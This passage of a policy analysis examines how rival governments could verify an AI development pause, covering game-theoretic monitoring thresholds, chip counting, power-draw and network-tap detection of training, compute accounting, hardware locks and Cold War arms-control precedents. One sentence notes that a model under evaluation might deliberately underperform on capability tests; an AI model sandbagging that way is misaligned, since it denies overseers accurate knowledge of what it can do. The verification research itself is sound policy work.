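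Halving the cost of monitoring raises the limit to about 1.07 in either direction. Doubling it eliminates the range, because each side would pay 1.72 for a pause worth only 1.5 more than a race. A payment from one side to the other can't make the deal acceptable to both, because both would lose by it. The range disappears when the unit cost reaches 47, about 75% above the baseline.

Ready-made verification could help because governments compare only the costs they still face when they negotiate. If they had already spent half the cost of monitoring on instruments and training, the limit on payments would rise from 0.64 to 1.07, even if the total cost stayed the same. If monitoring cost twice the baseline, early spending could make a deal possible where there was none. But each side would have spent 0.22 more in total than the deal was worth to it, so this would be a poor reason to build expensive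 monitoring.

A payment on signing doesn't affect the temptation to cheat, because the recipient keeps it either way. Delaying the payment until the end of the pause would give the recipient more reason to comply, but it would also tempt the payer to break out and avoid paying. Since the monitoring has to deter whichever side is more tempted, the largest workable payment falls from 0.64 to about 0.24.

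Compensation matters more when the two sides are unequal. Suppose the leader would hold 65 percent of control after either a race or a pause. The follower then gains less from pausing and more from a successful breakout, so deterring the follower takes a 48 percent chance of detection. After paying for that monitoring, the follower would be 0.17 worse off than in a race and would refuse. The leader would be 0.19 better off, so a payment of about 0.18 from the leader would leave both sides slightly better off than in a race.

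Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect concessions to go the other way, from the trailing state to a reluctant leader. They assume a deal that treats both sides equally, so the leader gives up its advantage by signing. In Gan's game, a pause preserves the leader's advantage, and the follower has to accept staying behind. Which side should make concessions therefore depends on whether the terms preserve the lead, and negotiators would have to settle that before they could discuss how large the concessions should be.

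Gan leaves out the transparency-security trade-off. Suppose each side suffers a fixed loss from what inspectors learn. A country bears this loss whether or not it cheats, so the chance of detection needed for deterrence stays at 32 percent. But the loss is subtracted from the gain from the deal. Above a loss of about 0.64 per side, the baseline range closes, and both countries race even though they can afford the monitors and the monitors would deter cheating. At half the monitoring cost, each side could tolerate a loss of about 1.07.

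One side's secrets may be more valuable than the other's. If inspection lowered the follower's payoff by 0.9 and the leader's by nothing, the follower would need at least 0.26 in compensation, and the leader could pay up to 0.64 and still benefit from the deal. With payments, a deal requires only that the combined security loss stay below about 1.28. Treating this loss as fixed still understates the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a rival that learned useful secrets might also do better in a race and so have less reason to stay in the deal.

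### Whether the injured side would resume racing

All of this depends on the injured country restarting development when it catches a cheater. By then it has lost the pause. Racing has a payoff of 1.0 and continuing to wait has a payoff of 0.6, so in the baseline it races. Restarting recovers half of strategic control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. But it also adds 0.6 in development costs and puts the country's own survival at greater risk, a loss of 0.2 in Gan's figures.

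The threat becomes less believable as racing becomes more dangerous. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from a two-sided race were higher than 40 percent, while the risk from a lone breakout stayed at 20 percent. If the race risk exceeded about 53 percent, the injured country would do better to keep waiting. Its rival could work this out too, so monitoring might not deter any breakouts even if it caught all of them.

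But if the race is too safe, the pause isn't worth the cost of monitoring. With the other inputs fixed, the baseline deal fails when the risk from racing is below about 27 percent, so it works only for governments that estimate the risk at roughly 27 to 53 percent. Neither limit comes from Gan. That range is surprisingly narrow given how much people disagree about the danger.

Two of Gan's variations show the same problem at high and low race risk. In one, Gan replaced the example's risks with those from the scenario behind the rest of the model, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and a completed pause has a 2.3 percent chance. The leader then preferred to keep waiting after catching a breakout, and its threat became credible only after about six months of pausing, when safety research had made a race more survivable. In the other, a race carried a 28 percent risk.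 The threat was credible from the start, but the pause's advantage over racing barely covered the cost of monitoring.

A dangerous race undermines the deal only if breaking out alone is much safer than racing. If a lone breakout carried more than a 34 percent risk, cheating would be worth less than the pause even with no monitoring. A government that fears its own AI as well as its rival's therefore needs much less monitoring. Cheating is hardest to deter when a technology seems safe enough for one country to develop in secret but too dangerous for two to develop in a race.

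Governments could make the threat more believable by keeping staff and compute on standby, so that restarting would be easier. But this would look a lot like preparing for a breakout, and inspectors would have to tell the two apart.

### Doubt about the rival and false alarms

Even with enough monitoring and a credible threat, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would do better by changing only its own choice. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 1.0 by cheating too. If it complies instead, it gets 1.0 when the monitors expose the rival in time and 0.6 when they don't, an average of about 0.73 at the 32 percent threshold. Gan therefore shows only that a deal can hold.

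Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find a similar pattern in a different game. When they set the harm from losing control of AI high enough, the race becomes a stag hunt, but it can still be stable for both states to race. In their account, the outcome then depends on diplomacy and how well each state signals its intentions.

At the minimum monitoring level of 32 percent, a country that is certain its rival will comply does equally well by complying or cheating. Any doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. More monitoring reduces both the gain from cheating and the loss from complying when the rival cheats. Extending Gan's baseline shows how much more monitoring is needed to allow for some doubt.

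| Chance of timely detection | Least confidence in the rival's compliance that makes complying worthwhile | Each side's gain over racing if both comply |
|---|---|---|
| 32 percent | 100 percent | 0.64 |
| 40 percent | 57 percent | 0.35 |
| 45 percent | 43 percent | 0.15 |
| 50 percent | 33 percent | None, because monitoring costs too much |

Rivals who distrust each other would want a chance of detection near the middle of the table, where little room is left for side payments and security costs. Cheaper monitoring would help them more than it would help rivals who already expect each other to comply. If monitoring cost half as much, a 50 percent chance of detection would still leave each side a gain of 0.72.

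Gan also assumes that every finding is true and that both countries accept it. *Inspection games*, the models that game theorists built for arms control and tax auditing, often drop that assumption. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) distinguishes false alarms from missed cheating, whereas the only error Gan's monitors make is to miss cheating.

Even fairly rare false alarms would make a deal less valuable. In another extension of Gan's example, a 10 percent chance that a false alarm ends the pause and restarts the race, whether or not anyone is cheating, lowers each side's gain in the baseline from 0.64 to 0.49. The bargaining range closes only when that chance reaches about 43 percent, so on these numbers a deal could survive a fairly high risk of false alarms.

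The harder problem is deciding what to do about an alarm. If deterrence works and nobody cheats, every alarm is false. A government that believed this would prefer to ignore alarms and keep the pause, but a rival that expected it to ignore them could cheat safely. The monitors therefore need a way to investigate an alarm within the response window, before anyone ends the pause. They also need to know how often their instruments are wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published false-alarm rate for attempts to detect AI training from a data center's power use.

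### Limits enforced by the chips

The deal described so far relies on detecting a violation and responding to it. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose another approach, using chips that block violations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor that could do this and could also prove to outsiders how a chip was used.

Aarne and Petrie compare deals that use only the reporting function with deals that also use the blocking function. Under a verification-only deal, a country can still run whatever it likes, but its rivals will see the violation or notice that the reports have stopped, and can then leave the deal. Under a hardware-enforced deal, the chips might refuse to train a model above a certain size unless it had passed safety checks. The main powers would have to cryptographically sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules would expire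 after perhaps three months, so nobody could keep using an old one.

They analyze the stability of both with a simpler game than Gan's. Cooperation is worth 1, winning a race is worth *U*, and losing it is worth nothing, the same as a catastrophe. If *D* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *W* is the chance that the first side to defect goes on to win, cooperation is stable when

*U* × (1 − *D*) × *W* < 1

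With *U* at 1.5 and *D* at 10 percent, a country should stay in the deal unless it thinks defecting first would give it more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 percent.

Aarne and Petrie think a verification-only deal would probably hold better than a hardware-enforced one, even though hardware enforcement keeps a government from abandoning the rules on a whim. If one side breaks a verification-only deal, the other still has unrestricted chips and can respond at once, so the first defector's chance of winning stays fairly close to 50 percent. Under a hardware-enforced deal, a country that found a way around the locks could use its chips freely while its rival's stayed restricted, and it could refuse to sign the update that would release them. A software flaw might also unlock huge numbers of chips at once.

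In Gan's baseline, the deal needs a response window of at least 6.9 months and has one of 12. If the injured country needed more than about five months to remove the restrictions from its own chips, the bargaining range would close, unless the locks discouraged cheating enough to keep it open.

Suppose that a lock stops four attempts in five, and that a failed attempt brings no loss and leaves no trace. Far fewer breakouts would succeed, but a government would still have reason to try, and the other side would still need a 32 percent chance of detecting an attempt that got through. If each attempt brought a loss of 0.1 on Gan's scale, the required chance would fall to about 9 percent. A lock therefore deters best when trying to break it brings a significant loss or leaves evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips that show signs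 of tampering help to identify violators but don't stop the tampering, so they also need some form of enforcement.

Verification-only deals have a different weakness. They can collapse very suddenly because both countries would still have many unrestricted chips, which they could immediately use for the dangerous methods the deal had prohibited. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this danger might make the deal more stable by giving both sides more reason to keep it. That is only partly convincing, because their game treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, so the cheated side never has a reason to hold back. In Gan's game, a country that has fallen behind still values its survival and might not respond if the resulting race looked dangerous enough.

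The case for hardware enforcement is strongest if a breakout could become decisive within hours, before any government could respond. Aarne and Petrie don't currently consider that plausible. If it became plausible, better detection would not help much, and governments would need hardware locks that worked the first time. Ansari lists built-in off-switches among the mechanisms that still lack working prototypes.

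## What can be checked today, and whether a rival would trust it

In Gan's example, a deal held once monitors had about a one-in-three chance of catching a breakout in time. Whether a government could reach those odds today depends on what it wants to check. It could start counting a rival's chips almost as soon as the rival let its inspectors in. Checking what those chips compute requires equipment that exists mostly as designs and prototypes, and finding banned research still depends heavily on someone who knows about it disclosing it.

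Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of AI agreement twice, first as if states had put them into effect in 2025 and then as if states had done so after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
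| Regulate data center computation | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Pauses and caps limit computation in data centers. Satellites and spies can't establish whether a rival is complying, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can at least count and monitor. The five-year estimate assumes serious effort, so time without that effort doesn't count toward it.

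### Counting and locating chips

The simplest check needs no new technology. Each country declares its AI chips, inspectors count them and install cameras to confirm that none go missing, and auditors track new chips from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this approach. This November 2024 paper is a survey by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence. The survey recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because many small ones can increasingly work together to train one model.

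These inspectors would learn how many chips a country has and where they are, but not what the chips are computing. They could begin immediately, but would need physical access.

A chip could also prove its location. A server at a known site sends it a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. A slow reply proves very little. This method would not require a visit to the owner's site and would reveal only a rough location. But the chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from somewhere else. The method therefore probably requires chips that resist tampering better than today's do.

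Counting chips also requires deciding how many are too few to matter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from MIRI under which nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth), or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. The treaty would also ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22.

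A rough calculation suggests why a limit of 16 chips might work. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work half the time, 16 chips would need about two weeks to reach the level that requires approval and four years to reach the banned level. A government could probably ignore one such cluster, but not hundreds of them working together.

Chips sold before counting began are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues would look for them with sales records, electricity data, spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Even so, Plan A estimates that a competent state might hide as much as 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute.

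### Training a model or only running one

A pause on training that let companies keep serving customers would depend on distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model).

One approach would extend the scramble plan's check for fast network links by limiting the connections between chips. The MIRI survey describes groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights during training, whereas most of what leaves a group of chips during inference is text. If a model has a trillion weights and each correction takes one byte, sending one full set of corrections over a link limited to 10 megabytes per second would take about 28 hours. A rack that serves text might need only a few megabytes per second.

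Inspectors would have to see the cables and monitor the links, but they wouldn't need to read any code. According to the survey, this is one of the more promising methods, and minor changes to existing technology would be enough. Its main weakness is that some training methods exchange data much less often. Researchers have published little about how well those methods work for the largest models, so nobody knows how much the limits would slow a determined cheater. The limits would also be awkward for services that send a lot of video.

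Another approach is to measure the electricity that chips use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI work), using a coil that measures current from outside the wire. Kimpson trained software only on permitted work, both idling and inference, and it flagged anything else. Inspectors would therefore not need examples of every way to cheat.

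The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of recorded training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, it caught all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are very good results for one chip, but at the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Monitors could ignore alarms from single chips and respond only when many went off together, which should happen during a large training run. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on only one false alarm. A government would also have more resources to disguise its work than Kimpson did.

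The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If an operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software can learn to accept training as normal and then miss it without any sign that something is wrong. Someone the inspecting side trusts would have to watch the recording being made. The MIRI survey similarly judged that classifying work by power use would probably be difficult against a hostile state, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code.

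A more revealing approach records the data moving between chips or leaving the building. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which network taps copy this traffic. The data center's owner then commits to the records, for example by handing over a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. The inspecting side later picks records at random, and a facility cut off from outside networks tests whether the declared work would have produced them. The inspecting side doesn't see the traffic itself.

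Random selection keeps the cost down. If a fraction *f* of the records are false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent are false, that chance falls to 26 percent, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95 percent. That is still a tiny share of what a large data center does in a day.

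According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, traffic records collected by taps could help prove that a data center ran only approved models, did no unreported training, and didn't use its models for forbidden purposes. They could also show that a safety test examined the real model instead of a decoy. But the taps have to capture everything that matters, so the data center's owner must have no other way to get hidden results out.

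Records that match the declared work also don't prove that the work was allowed. Inspectors could read the declared program to see whether it trains a model, but they might learn trade secrets from it. Researchers have proposed limiting the data and computation that any one job can use, so that no job is large enough to be a useful step in training. It isn't yet clear whether such limits would work against new training methods.

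Cryptography might let inspectors check a computation without repeating it or seeing the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the computing needed for ordinary inference. That is far too much to prove every response, but if inspectors demanded proof for one response in 10,000, it would add less than 1 percent to the total computing.

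FlashProve shows where a response came from, but it can't show that the company's other chips were idle. A company could prove every response from one rack while training a forbidden model on the next. The proofs would therefore have to be combined with a count of the chips and some record of what each one was doing.

### Whether a training run stayed under a limit

A cap allows some training, so inspectors have to measure the size of that training. The usual proposal is compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of its jobs and the chip-hours each one used, and inspectors confirm a sample by rerunning parts of those jobs. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

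Even small errors in estimating a data center's computation can leave room for a large run. Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s and inspectors review its accounts every 90 days. The chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours between reviews. With the same assumptions about chip speed as before, the 10^24 operations banned by the MIRI draft would take about 560,000 chip-hours, or 2.6 percent of the total. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of no more than 10 percent error for estimating computation from power use. A cheater able to exploit all of that error could hide nearly four banned runs. Random errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of chips, but a consistent error that the operator knew about would not.

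With a cap of 10^26 operations, a forbidden run would take more than twice the data center's entire capacity for those 90 days, so even a crude meter would show if most of the declared work had not taken place. Governments may still have reason to prefer a low cap, because it leaves a margin before a run becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because that margin shrinks as algorithms improve. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as much computation as their limit allows.

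Compute accounting is still mostly a design. Rerunning jobs requires computers that both sides trust to keep secrets, and nobody has built a facility like that for the United States and China. Researchers also need better ways to recognize code and data designed to pass a partial check.

A deal might instead limit what models can do. Inspectors would then have to test the right model without copying it. Confidential computing could help confirm that the tested model is the one in use. But the MIRI survey describes the science of testing models as immature, and a model might do badly on the tests on purpose.

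### Whether banned research is under way

A ban on certain kinds of research, such as work on AI that improves itself, is probably the hardest promise to check. An experiment that leads to a better algorithm may use few chips, and a researcher could write the result on a sheet of paper. Scher and colleagues would outlaw such research and combine several methods to look for violations. Whole-lab inspection would help at known companies, if governments agreed to it.

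Other methods rely on people who know about a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the American research organization RAND, discusses whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. All three have precedents and need no new technology. How well they would work is unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

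Suppose 500 people know about a forbidden project and each has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 63 percent. With only 50 people, it falls to about 10 percent. These figures may be too high, since a government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely. AI agents could also take over much of the research, so fewer people would need to know about the project.

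Company records are another source of evidence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job, including who ran it, which model and data it used, and how many GPU-hours it took. Each company would then publish the share of its compute that went to making AI more capable. In the paper's example disclosures, that share is 66 percent without pacing and 20 percent with it.

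Dean and Larsen don't think basic logging could withstand the pressure to cheat in a slowdown. They argue that further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If this means 6 percent of a company's compute, a company that reported using 20 percent might be using 26 percent, which would still be a large cut. But the same error would be far too large for a complete ban, because a company with a million chips could have 60,000 doing forbidden work.

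Governments already have a little of this information. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China have laws or initiatives that require companies to report on their AI systems, but adds that such reports don't replace outside checks. A rival would have even less reason to rely on these reports, because they go to the government it suspects.

### Six layers at different stages

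Baker and colleagues combine the technical and human methods into six layers of verification. They consider activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and assume that states would try hard to hide violations. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle verify a deal by itself.

| Layer | State of readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Some versions are common, but stronger ones need new designs | Rivals may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
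| Network taps | Engineers still have to design them or find suitable existing ones | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Sensors such as power meters | Analysts can't yet reliably work out what the readings should be | Checking the results probably requires computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Ready to set up | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
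| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | People may lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | In use, and possible without permission | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Several weak layers help if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each had a 15 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, together they would have a 39 percent chance, which is above the 32 percent needed in Gan's baseline. But taps and sensors can only monitor chips that inspectors know about. Both would miss a secret data center, so the other side would have to rely on people and spies.

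Baker and colleagues think the layers based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but cheaters will probably be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Similarly, according to the MIRI survey, inspections could begin at once, but the vast majority of the methods it covers need years of research. The quickest major exception is one version of a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips, with an estimated design and testing time of less than two years. Two years have now passed, and the public projects are still using test racks. The estimate wasn't necessarily wrong, because it assumed that someone would make the effort.

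Scher and colleagues believed in November 2025 that their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. Harack and colleagues had rated data center rules unverifiable earlier that year. Secrecy again explains most of the difference. The draft treaty would give inspectors continuous physical access from the start and keep nearly all training runs very small, while Harack and colleagues assumed that states would still protect their secrets.

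In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, an overview from December 1, David (in Somerville) (2026) writes as a non-expert that pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Inspectors and satellites would check compliance until better tools let the data centers reopen. This seems right for any deal that has to rule out hidden training without exposing much. An idle data center is easy to recognize because it uses little power and gives off little heat. But a shutdown would take away the AI services that people and businesses use, which would make far fewer governments willing to accept it.

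In Gan's example, monitoring costs money and makes cheating less attractive. In practice, better monitoring with ready-made tools could also make the pause itself much cheaper by letting inference continue, a benefit the example leaves out. Even two governments that fully trusted each other's inspectors might refuse a shutdown but accept a pause that kept existing services running.

### What the test racks can show

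Lucid's test rack is inside a government-funded research institute in Europe that uses its computers for real work. The rack will have 16 H100s in two servers. Lucid plans to test claims about where the chips are, how their owner is using them, and which model they have loaded. Several sources of evidence will have to agree. For example, the system will compare a signed list of jobs with measurements of power and network traffic.

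Lucid doesn't see in advance how the institute plans to attack the system. To pass, the system has to detect when someone moves the chips without permission or sends more network traffic than the rules allow. It also has to meet the 10 percent target for power readings, and Lucid has to fix every serious software flaw the testers find.

The 18-month project has just started. Lucid says the project will not produce "a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, or how to make sure workers have installed that many devices correctly. By coincidence, 16 H100s is also the largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored.

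Besides its pilot for rerunning declared work, Amodo Design is working on power analysis, network taps, and ways to prove that a computer's memory has been wiped. If inspectors could wipe memory regularly, it would be harder for a cheater to build up the results of hidden training. In an early test, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A data center that had to do this often would lose most of its working time.

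Amodo also publishes a status report on the field, which Lucid Computing summarizes. The basic algorithms for checking work by rerunning it have improved a lot, but most of what would turn them into a working system has not kept up. The report grades physical security, the secure computers that would rerun the work, and assurance that taps are correctly installed as "not on track". At the time of the report, attempts to break the rerun method had not begun. Governments could therefore have the algorithms ready but no way to prove that a tap is connected to the right cable.

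The field is small but growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. Researchers can apply to test their equipment at a commercial data center site in California, according to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*. The site has one cabinet installed, and Lucid doesn't guarantee any GPUs.

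### Ready for one side but not the other

Even if a tool passed all these tests, only one of the two governments might trust it. The inspecting side worries that a device will miss cheating or send false reports, while the side under inspection worries that it will leak secrets or let someone disable the data center. American engineers can satisfy Washington on both counts by building the device themselves, but that gives Beijing a reason to worry about both.

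A bank can already use confidential computing to keep its data private from a cloud provider, and NVIDIA measured very little slowdown when it turned the feature on in a current system running a large version of Qwen, a Chinese model. Rival powers would find this protection much harder to trust. In a restraint deal, China would have to believe that an American supplier had left no backdoor. The United States would still risk Chinese experts extracting the keys, and the MIRI survey expresses doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. If the data center used Chinese chips, Washington would also have to worry about the supplier.

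Mathematical proofs avoid part of this problem. According to Lawfare, one country can run agreed code on its private data, and the other can confirm that the result is correct without seeing the data. Chinese engineers could write their own software to check an American proof, so they wouldn't have to trust the company that produced it. But the proof covers only the submitted computation, and finding out whether others took place still requires hardware in the building.

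Engineers can also use parts simple enough for both sides to understand. A passive optical splitter, for example, copies the light in a fiber and has no processor that someone could reprogram. To choose which records to check, the two sides can generate a random number together. Each picks a secret number and sends the other a sealed commitment to it. They then reveal the numbers and combine them, and neither side can control the result if the other chose at random.

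*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* presents the network-tap design, which separates collecting evidence from judging it, so the two sides don't have to agree on one complex processor that does both. This looks like a more realistic goal than a chip that Washington and Beijing would both certify. But the design still needs criticism on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory, and both governments would have to trust the simpler parts.

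Governments could inspect a random sample of those parts. Suppose an American company delivers 20 identical devices and has tampered with four of them. If Chinese engineers choose ten at random and take them apart, they have a 96 percent chance of examining at least one bad device. If they find nothing wrong, they can install the other ten. This works well for a splitter, but the engineers might examine a bad modern chip without recognizing it. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved problem.

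### Developing the tools together

These difficulties are a reason to involve both countries while engineers are still designing the tools. In a paper published by the Safe AI Forum on November 24, Shih and colleagues discuss how Chinese and American researchers might do verification research that both sides trust. They begin by turning broad aims into specific, checkable claims. "Keep AI under human control" is too vague to test. A promise that a certain data center will run only approved models for six months is specific enough, although the two governments may disagree about whether it would keep anyone safe.

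The three approaches to verification require trust in different things. Under oversight, each government has to trust the inspectors and the access they receive. With proofs, it has to trust the mathematics and the software, which its own experts can study. With checks built into the infrastructure, it has to trust the equipment and the people who install and maintain it. Combining the approaches would keep a hidden flaw in one device from ruining the whole system, but it would also give each government more to object to.

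Joint work on verification has hardly begun. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a March 2026 meeting where researchers from the Safe AI Forum and Chinese scholars at Fudan University compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. Such meetings can help the two sides agree on terms, but they don't let Chinese engineers take a verification device apart or American engineers see how it would work with Chinese chips.

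Each side may also learn less from joint tests than it hopes. A government that found a flaw would want it fixed if it meant to comply, so that its rival couldn't exploit it, but if it meant to cheat, it would say nothing and approve the device. Beijing's approval would therefore not fully reassure Washington, or vice versa. Both would still want outside testers who gain something from finding flaws, and enough time for their own experts to examine the device in private.

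That time comes on top of the published schedules. If Lucid's system survives 18 months of attacks in Europe and Beijing then wants a year to examine it, the system will be two and a half years away from use in a deal. Chinese experts who had access to the design and took part in the tests from the start could do much of that examination during the first 18 months.

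## Past agreements whose verification had to be built or negotiated

Governments have several times signed arms agreements before they had the means to check them or had settled how inspectors would work. Five such cases give a rough idea of how much time early preparation can save. A treaty normally binds its parties only once it enters into force, after ratification, so the table shows the time from signature to entry into force and from signature to the first inspection or on-site measurement.

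| Agreement | Start of talks to signature | Signature to entry into force | Signature to first inspection or on-site measurement | Main cause of the wait after signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (signed July 1974) | 5 weeks | 16 years 5 months | 14 years 1 month | Politics, and doubt about how to measure explosions |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (December 1987) | 6 years | 6 months | 7 months | Ratification |
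| START I (July 1991) | 9 years | 3 years 4 months | 3 years 7 months | The collapse of the Soviet Union |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (January 1993) | About 13 years | 4 years 3 months | 4 years 5 months | Ratification by enough countries |
| New START (April 2010) | About 1 year | 10 months | 1 year | Ratification |

### Sixteen years for a test limit

The 1963 test ban left underground explosions of any size legal. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev recalls that both superpowers kept testing intensively. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Ifft, the deputy head of the American team, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the two delegations wrote the whole treaty in five weeks, and credits clear goals from political leaders and unusual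 informality. Scientists from either side could walk to the blackboard during a formal meeting and argue about how to measure an explosion.

Seismologists can estimate an explosion's size from the shaking it causes thousands of kilometers away, but the estimate depends on the rock. The rock at the Soviet test site was harder than at the American one and absorbed less of the blast, so a formula that worked in Nevada could overestimate the size of a Soviet test. The negotiators knew this, so their treaty required each side to tell the other the yields and locations of some past tests and to describe the rock at its test sites.

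Neither side had to hand over these data until both had ratified the treaty, which turned out to be a serious mistake. In 1976 the two governments promised to observe the limit while they waited for ratification, but didn't exchange the data. American newspaper columnists then began to report leaked accusations of Soviet cheating. Scientists couldn't refute them, because the same seismic reading could fit a yield above or below 150 kilotons. These suspicions made it harder to ratify the treaty and so to get the data that might have eased them. British seismologists allowed for the difference in rock and produced lower estimates of Soviet yields. After years of argument, experts accepted that the British figures were more accurate.

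Exchanging the data at signature would have taken little effort and might have prevented much of this. But it might not have saved the treaty, because hardly anyone in Washington wanted it. Supporters of nuclear testing feared the treaty would lead to a complete ban, and many supporters of a complete ban thought it was a distraction.

The Reagan administration decided that distant seismic stations were not accurate enough and wanted to measure explosions from close by. Its method, CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it travels, which shows the wave's speed, and close to the explosion that speed depends on the yield. In 1986 Reagan offered to negotiate further limits on testing if Gorbachev would first help solve the verification problem. Formal talks began in November 1987.

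Each country then let the other measure one of its explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and American scientists measured one in Kazakhstan on September 14. Seismologists also used the second explosion to check their own methods. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (*Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, 1990) recorded it at four stations within 750 kilometers and estimated a yield of 118 kilotons, using a formula based on tests in Nevada. Ifft reports that both governments were satisfied with the cable method. Egel and Vaynman (*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, 2021) cite joint experiments of this kind as a reason the two sides changed their minds about what their instruments could do.

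The first measurement took place nine months after formal talks began, but the new verification rules took almost two more years, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. The two governments could probably have run the experiment earlier if both had wanted to, since the Reagan administration had been promoting the cable method since 1983 and the Soviet Union had a similar one. The new rules got little use. Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests, but the Americans never monitored a Soviet test under the treaty because Gorbachev halted testing in 1991.

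The negotiators also had to distinguish weapons tests from peaceful explosions. Both countries had used nuclear explosions for civilian projects such as excavation, and no instrument could detect an explosion's purpose. They agreed to treat any explosion inside a declared test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful, covered by a separate treaty with the same 150-kiloton limit on individual explosions. An AI agreement would face a similar problem, and it could set rules for a training run according to where it takes place, so that inspectors would not have to judge how the owner intended to use the model.

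### Six years of talks before the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Talks began in November 1981, broke off two years later when American missiles arrived in Europe, and resumed in March 1985.

Verification seems to explain little of those six years. In *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) list the four disputes that blocked agreement until late in the talks: which weapons to include, whether to count missiles in Asia, how far the American missiles could fly, and whether to count British and French forces. The United States called for strict verification in its draft of February 1982 without saying what that would involve. It proposed a full system in March 1987 and a detailed inspection protocol that September,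 when foreign ministers had already agreed that their leaders would sign in December. The negotiators worked almost around the clock for two months to finish.

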